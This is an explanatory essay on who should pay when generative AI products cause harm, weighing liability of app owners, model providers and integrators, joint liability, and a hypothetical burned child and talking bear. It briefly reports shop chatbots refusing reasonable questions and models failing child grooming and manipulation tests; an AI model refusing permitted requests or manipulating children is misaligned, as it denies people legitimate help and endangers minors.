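An owner can still choose a safer model without knowing how it works. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites scores from KORA, a child safety test for AI models in which higher scores mean safer behaviour. Scores on emotional grooming and manipulation ranged from 0% for Grok 4 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4o, which PIRG found in the Kumma bear, scored 8%. FoloToy could not have looked up these scores when it built the bear, but toy makers now can. An owner that finds no suitable model can leave the chatbot out of the toy.

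This answer works well when the owner has given children a model meant for adults. It works badly when an image model has a rare fault, which a careful lottery could miss even after checking 3,000 test pictures.

### Holding the model provider liable

A provider can often fix a fault once for every customer. OpenAI's score on the same KORA measure rose from 8% with GPT-4o to 90% with GPT-5.2, then fell to 77% with GPT-5.4. Hilbert takes such changes as evidence of providers' commercial choices rather than a technical limit. The fall could also have been an accidental side effect of training, but a provider that ran the test before release would have noticed it.

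*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law. Under this approach, liability should fall on the party that can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. Suppose 1,000 apps use an image model that sometimes undresses people. The provider could correct the model for $500,000, or each app owner could add a filter for $3,000, which comes to $3 million in total, so the provider should make the fix. But if a single toy tells children where to find matches, a $3,000 filter added by the toy maker is cheaper than changing the model, and the model can still give adults a useful answer.

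The cheapest way to prevent harm depends on the fault and may involve more than one company. According to the book, when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will tend to spend too little on prevention. This is a strong argument against making either the owner or the provider solely liable.

Cobbe and colleagues also object that providers keep control over how customers use their services while disclaiming responsibility for the results. According to a review of the paper on the legal site Jotwell, the difficulty of assigning blame among many contributors has already led to arguments for strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, and for enterprise liability, which makes a business liable for the harms its activities typically cause.

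Providers would reply that they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. If they had to pay for every bad outcome, they might block harmless requests or stop selling to small customers. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a shop's chatbot that refuses reasonable questions about cleaning products or BB guns because the model provider considers those topics unsafe. Heavier liability would probably cause more refusals of this kind.

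Prices might rise too. At 5 cents a picture, one award of $250,000 would take all the revenue from five million pictures. If such awards occurred once in 500 million pictures, they would add only 0.05 cents to the cost of each picture, but nobody knows the true rate. A large provider could absorb a year with unusually many awards more easily than a small one, so this rule could leave app owners with fewer suppliers to choose from.

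On foresight, Hilbert replies that a provider has to predict only the kind of harm, not the exact output. The maker of a fair die does not choose which number comes up, but does choose how many sides the die has. Since PIRG's tests in 2025, no large provider can plausibly call a chatbot in a children's toy an unforeseeable use. A provider could still fairly say it did not foresee what one toy maker would do after lying about its product.

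### Joint liability

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates joint liability with a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1% at fault, one defendant 1% and the other 98%. If each defendant owes only its own share, the first pays $1,000 and the second $98,000. Under joint liability, the victim can collect the whole $99,000 from either. She doesn't have to work out who did what, and she still gets paid if one defendant has no money. Washington State and the EU use forms of this rule.

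Nguyen and colleagues also found a less obvious reason to support it. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI and to divide the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, its user and the AI system itself. About 36% put some blame on the AI. The researchers then told participants that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Depending on the measure, participants moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI.

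If a jury assigns part of the blame to a user who cannot pay, joint liability lets the victim collect that share from the company. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest a narrow rule of joint liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The rule would help less with a holiday picture, because the visitor is both the user and the victim. Her damages would normally still be reduced by her own share of the blame.

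Joint liability can seem unfair because a company 1% at fault might have to pay 99% of the loss. It can ask the others to reimburse it, but they can't pay if they are bankrupt. Some American states apply joint liability only to a defendant with more than half of the fault. That protects minor contributors, but it could also release a model provider that was 40% at fault from joint liability and leave the victim to pursue a toy maker with no money for the rest.

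Another worry is that jurors who know the rule will exaggerate a rich company's fault to make sure the victim gets paid. In the experiment, explaining such rules rarely changed how participants divided the blame. But they worked alone online, without hearing lawyers' arguments or discussing the case with other jurors.

The experiment treated the app owner and the model provider as one company, so it does not show how people would divide fault between them. Nguyen and colleagues leave that division mainly to contracts, since both sides are probably corporations that can negotiate. This makes sense for their example, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not for a small toy maker that accepts OpenAI's standard terms online.

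Under a 2026 Colorado law, when an automated system contributes to certain discriminatory decisions, courts divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law does not cover cases such as an embarrassing holiday picture or a talking toy.

### Dividing the cost by influence

Hilbert proposes dividing responsibility across five layers of an AI product: choosing the goal the model will learn to pursue, training it, building it into a product for a particular audience, giving it requests, and watching for harm after launch. For each layer, a court would ask which decisions a party made, whether those decisions foreseeably caused the harm, and how large a share that party should bear. If the contributions can't be cleanly separated, Hilbert accepts joint liability.

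Hilbert, who has testified as an expert in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, bases the proposal on human intention. A party whose intention was more specific to the harmful output bears more responsibility. This criterion fits the Washington's Lottery case poorly, because the lottery's most specific known intention was for everyone to be clothed. In such a case, it is more useful to ask what the lottery should have foreseen and what it could have prevented. The proposal allows for both questions, so it can work without much emphasis on intention.

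*The following example and its shares are hypothetical.* A talking toy bear explains to a six-year-old how to light a match. She tries it, burns her hand, and suffers $100,000 in losses. The toy maker had hired an integrator to connect the bear to a provider's model.

| Layer | What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and training | Provider's safeguards weakened in long conversations, and it had not warned customers | Provider, 30% |
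| Building the product | Integrator left out a filter on the answers | Integrator, 20% |
| Building the product | Toy maker aimed the bear at small children and tested only short conversations | Toy maker, 35% |
| Requests | Child asked an ordinary question | Child, 0% |
| After launch | Toy maker ignored two earlier complaints | Toy maker, 15% |

The toy maker's total share is 50%. The next table shows who pays under each rule. If the toy maker is bankrupt, the other two companies cover its unpaid share under joint liability, in proportion to their own shares.

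| Who is liable | Toy maker can pay | Toy maker is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| App owner only | Toy maker pays $100,000 | Family gets nothing |
| Provider only | Provider pays $100,000 | Provider pays $100,000 |
| Each company for its own share | Toy maker pays $50,000, provider $30,000, integrator $20,000 | Provider pays $30,000, integrator $20,000; family loses $50,000 |
| All companies jointly | Same shares once the companies settle | Provider pays $60,000, integrator $40,000 |

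The burn is a single injury that the companies caused together, so Hilbert's exception for joint liability would probably apply. The shares of fault would then determine only how the companies split the damages between themselves, and a contract could change that split. If the integrator had promised to cover all the provider's losses, it could owe the full $100,000 in the last case, despite being only 20% at fault.

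No measurement shows that the provider's share should be 30% rather than 20%. Hilbert acknowledges that each layer affects the later ones, so a court cannot calculate the shares by multiplying separate probabilities. In a $100,000 dispute, ten percentage points are worth $10,000, which could easily be less than the cost of an expert witness. Fixed default shares would be cheaper but sometimes unfair.

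For cases with several suppliers, Hilbert points to Superfund, the American law on cleaning up polluted land. In Hilbert's summary, each contributor is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. Courts have often been stricter, making one polluter liable for the whole cost unless it could show a reasonable basis for dividing it. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), two railway companies showed such a basis. They owned 19% of the site and had leased out their part for 45% of the time that the polluting business operated. Two chemicals spilled there accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination. The trial court multiplied these figures to get about 6%, then raised the share to 9% to allow for error. The Supreme Court accepted the result.

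AI products have no equivalent of acres and years of use. But putting the burden of proof on the companies could still be useful, because they, not the family, would have to find out what happened beyond the accountability horizon, and they would have a reason to keep records. A provider with good logs might easily prove that its share was small, while a toy maker could struggle to prove anything about a model it cannot inspect. For this to be fair, the toy maker would need access to the provider's test results.

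### Which remedies people are likely to get

A product can keep causing harm after a court has divided the fault. Hopkins and colleagues use their hypothetical case of a transcription update that makes sepsis warnings less accurate to predict which remedies are likely in different markets. They do not count the remedies injured people have actually received.

When one company controls the whole product, it can find and fix a defect more easily. But it has little reason to admit fault or pay, and it may put off fixing a problem that affects only a few hospitals. In a market of many small companies, hospitals can switch products, and suppliers are more likely to offer refunds or discounts. But the new product may depend on the same faulty transcription model, and the product's maker may not know that.

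A third possibility is that one company dominates the supply of models while the other firms remain independent. The company that runs the hospitals' patient records could then notice that an update has made the warnings worse and press for a fix. Hospitals might still have to give up a whole package of services to drop one faulty part.

Wrapper apps combine features of these markets, with a few large model providers and many small app makers. A family can replace one talking bear with another, but both may use the same model. A dissatisfied toy maker may get a discount from its supplier, but that doesn't help the child. Even a full refund for a $100 bear would not adequately compensate a child for a burn.

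Joint liability can help the family get compensation, but someone still has to make the bear safe. Reed and colleagues would assign regulatory duties according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could prevent. Under that approach, a regulator could require the provider to correct the model's weakness in long conversations, the integrator to add a filter, and the toy maker to stop sales until both had finished.

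### Open-weight models, bankrupt owners and public bodies

Holding the app owner liable is easiest to justify when the app uses an open-weight model, because the owner or its integrator can examine and test the model for as long as necessary. It is harder to justify holding the model's developer liable, since it may have earned nothing from the model and cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded. A developer that faced unlimited liability for those copies might stop releasing models.

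Hilbert would let adequate warnings move responsibility from the developer to the companies and people who use the model. Hilbert would also shift some responsibility from the developer to whoever removes the model's safeguards. Letting a warning shift responsibility is reasonable when it clearly describes the fault, but a general statement that outputs may be harmful should not be enough. A developer that knew its image model undressed people in ordinary photos should still bear a share. Joint liability could also make the developer pay for everyone else's mistakes, so there is a good case for limiting the liability of a free model's developer to its own share.

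The biggest problem with making only the owner liable is that the injured person has nobody else to claim from if the owner is bankrupt. Joint liability moves that risk to the provider and the integrator. They would then have a reason to ask whether a toy maker has insurance before helping it reach children, though this could also shut out careful small firms that cannot afford a policy.

A shared fund is another option. Hilbert describes the American vaccine injury fund, which is financed by a tax on each dose, and a common insurance fund that nuclear operators must pay into. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI could pay a family without anyone having to prove which company was at fault. But if careful and careless providers paid the same rate, the fund would give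 them little reason to improve, so Hilbert proposes such funds alongside liability for fault.

A public body usually has the money to pay, but the law may protect it from the claim. If a federal agency owns the app and is immune, a rule that makes only the app owner liable leaves the injured person with nothing. Joint liability could make the suppliers pay the agency's share, but they would probably charge the government more. It would be simpler for the government to give up its immunity for AI products it offers to the public.

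Making only the provider liable would avoid the immunity problem, but it would let officials escape responsibility for their choice of product. Cobbe and colleagues take accountability to mean having to explain one's actions to a body that can impose consequences. The officials behind realfood.gov could not rewrite Grok's answers, but they could explain to Congress why they chose it and what they checked before sending parents to it.
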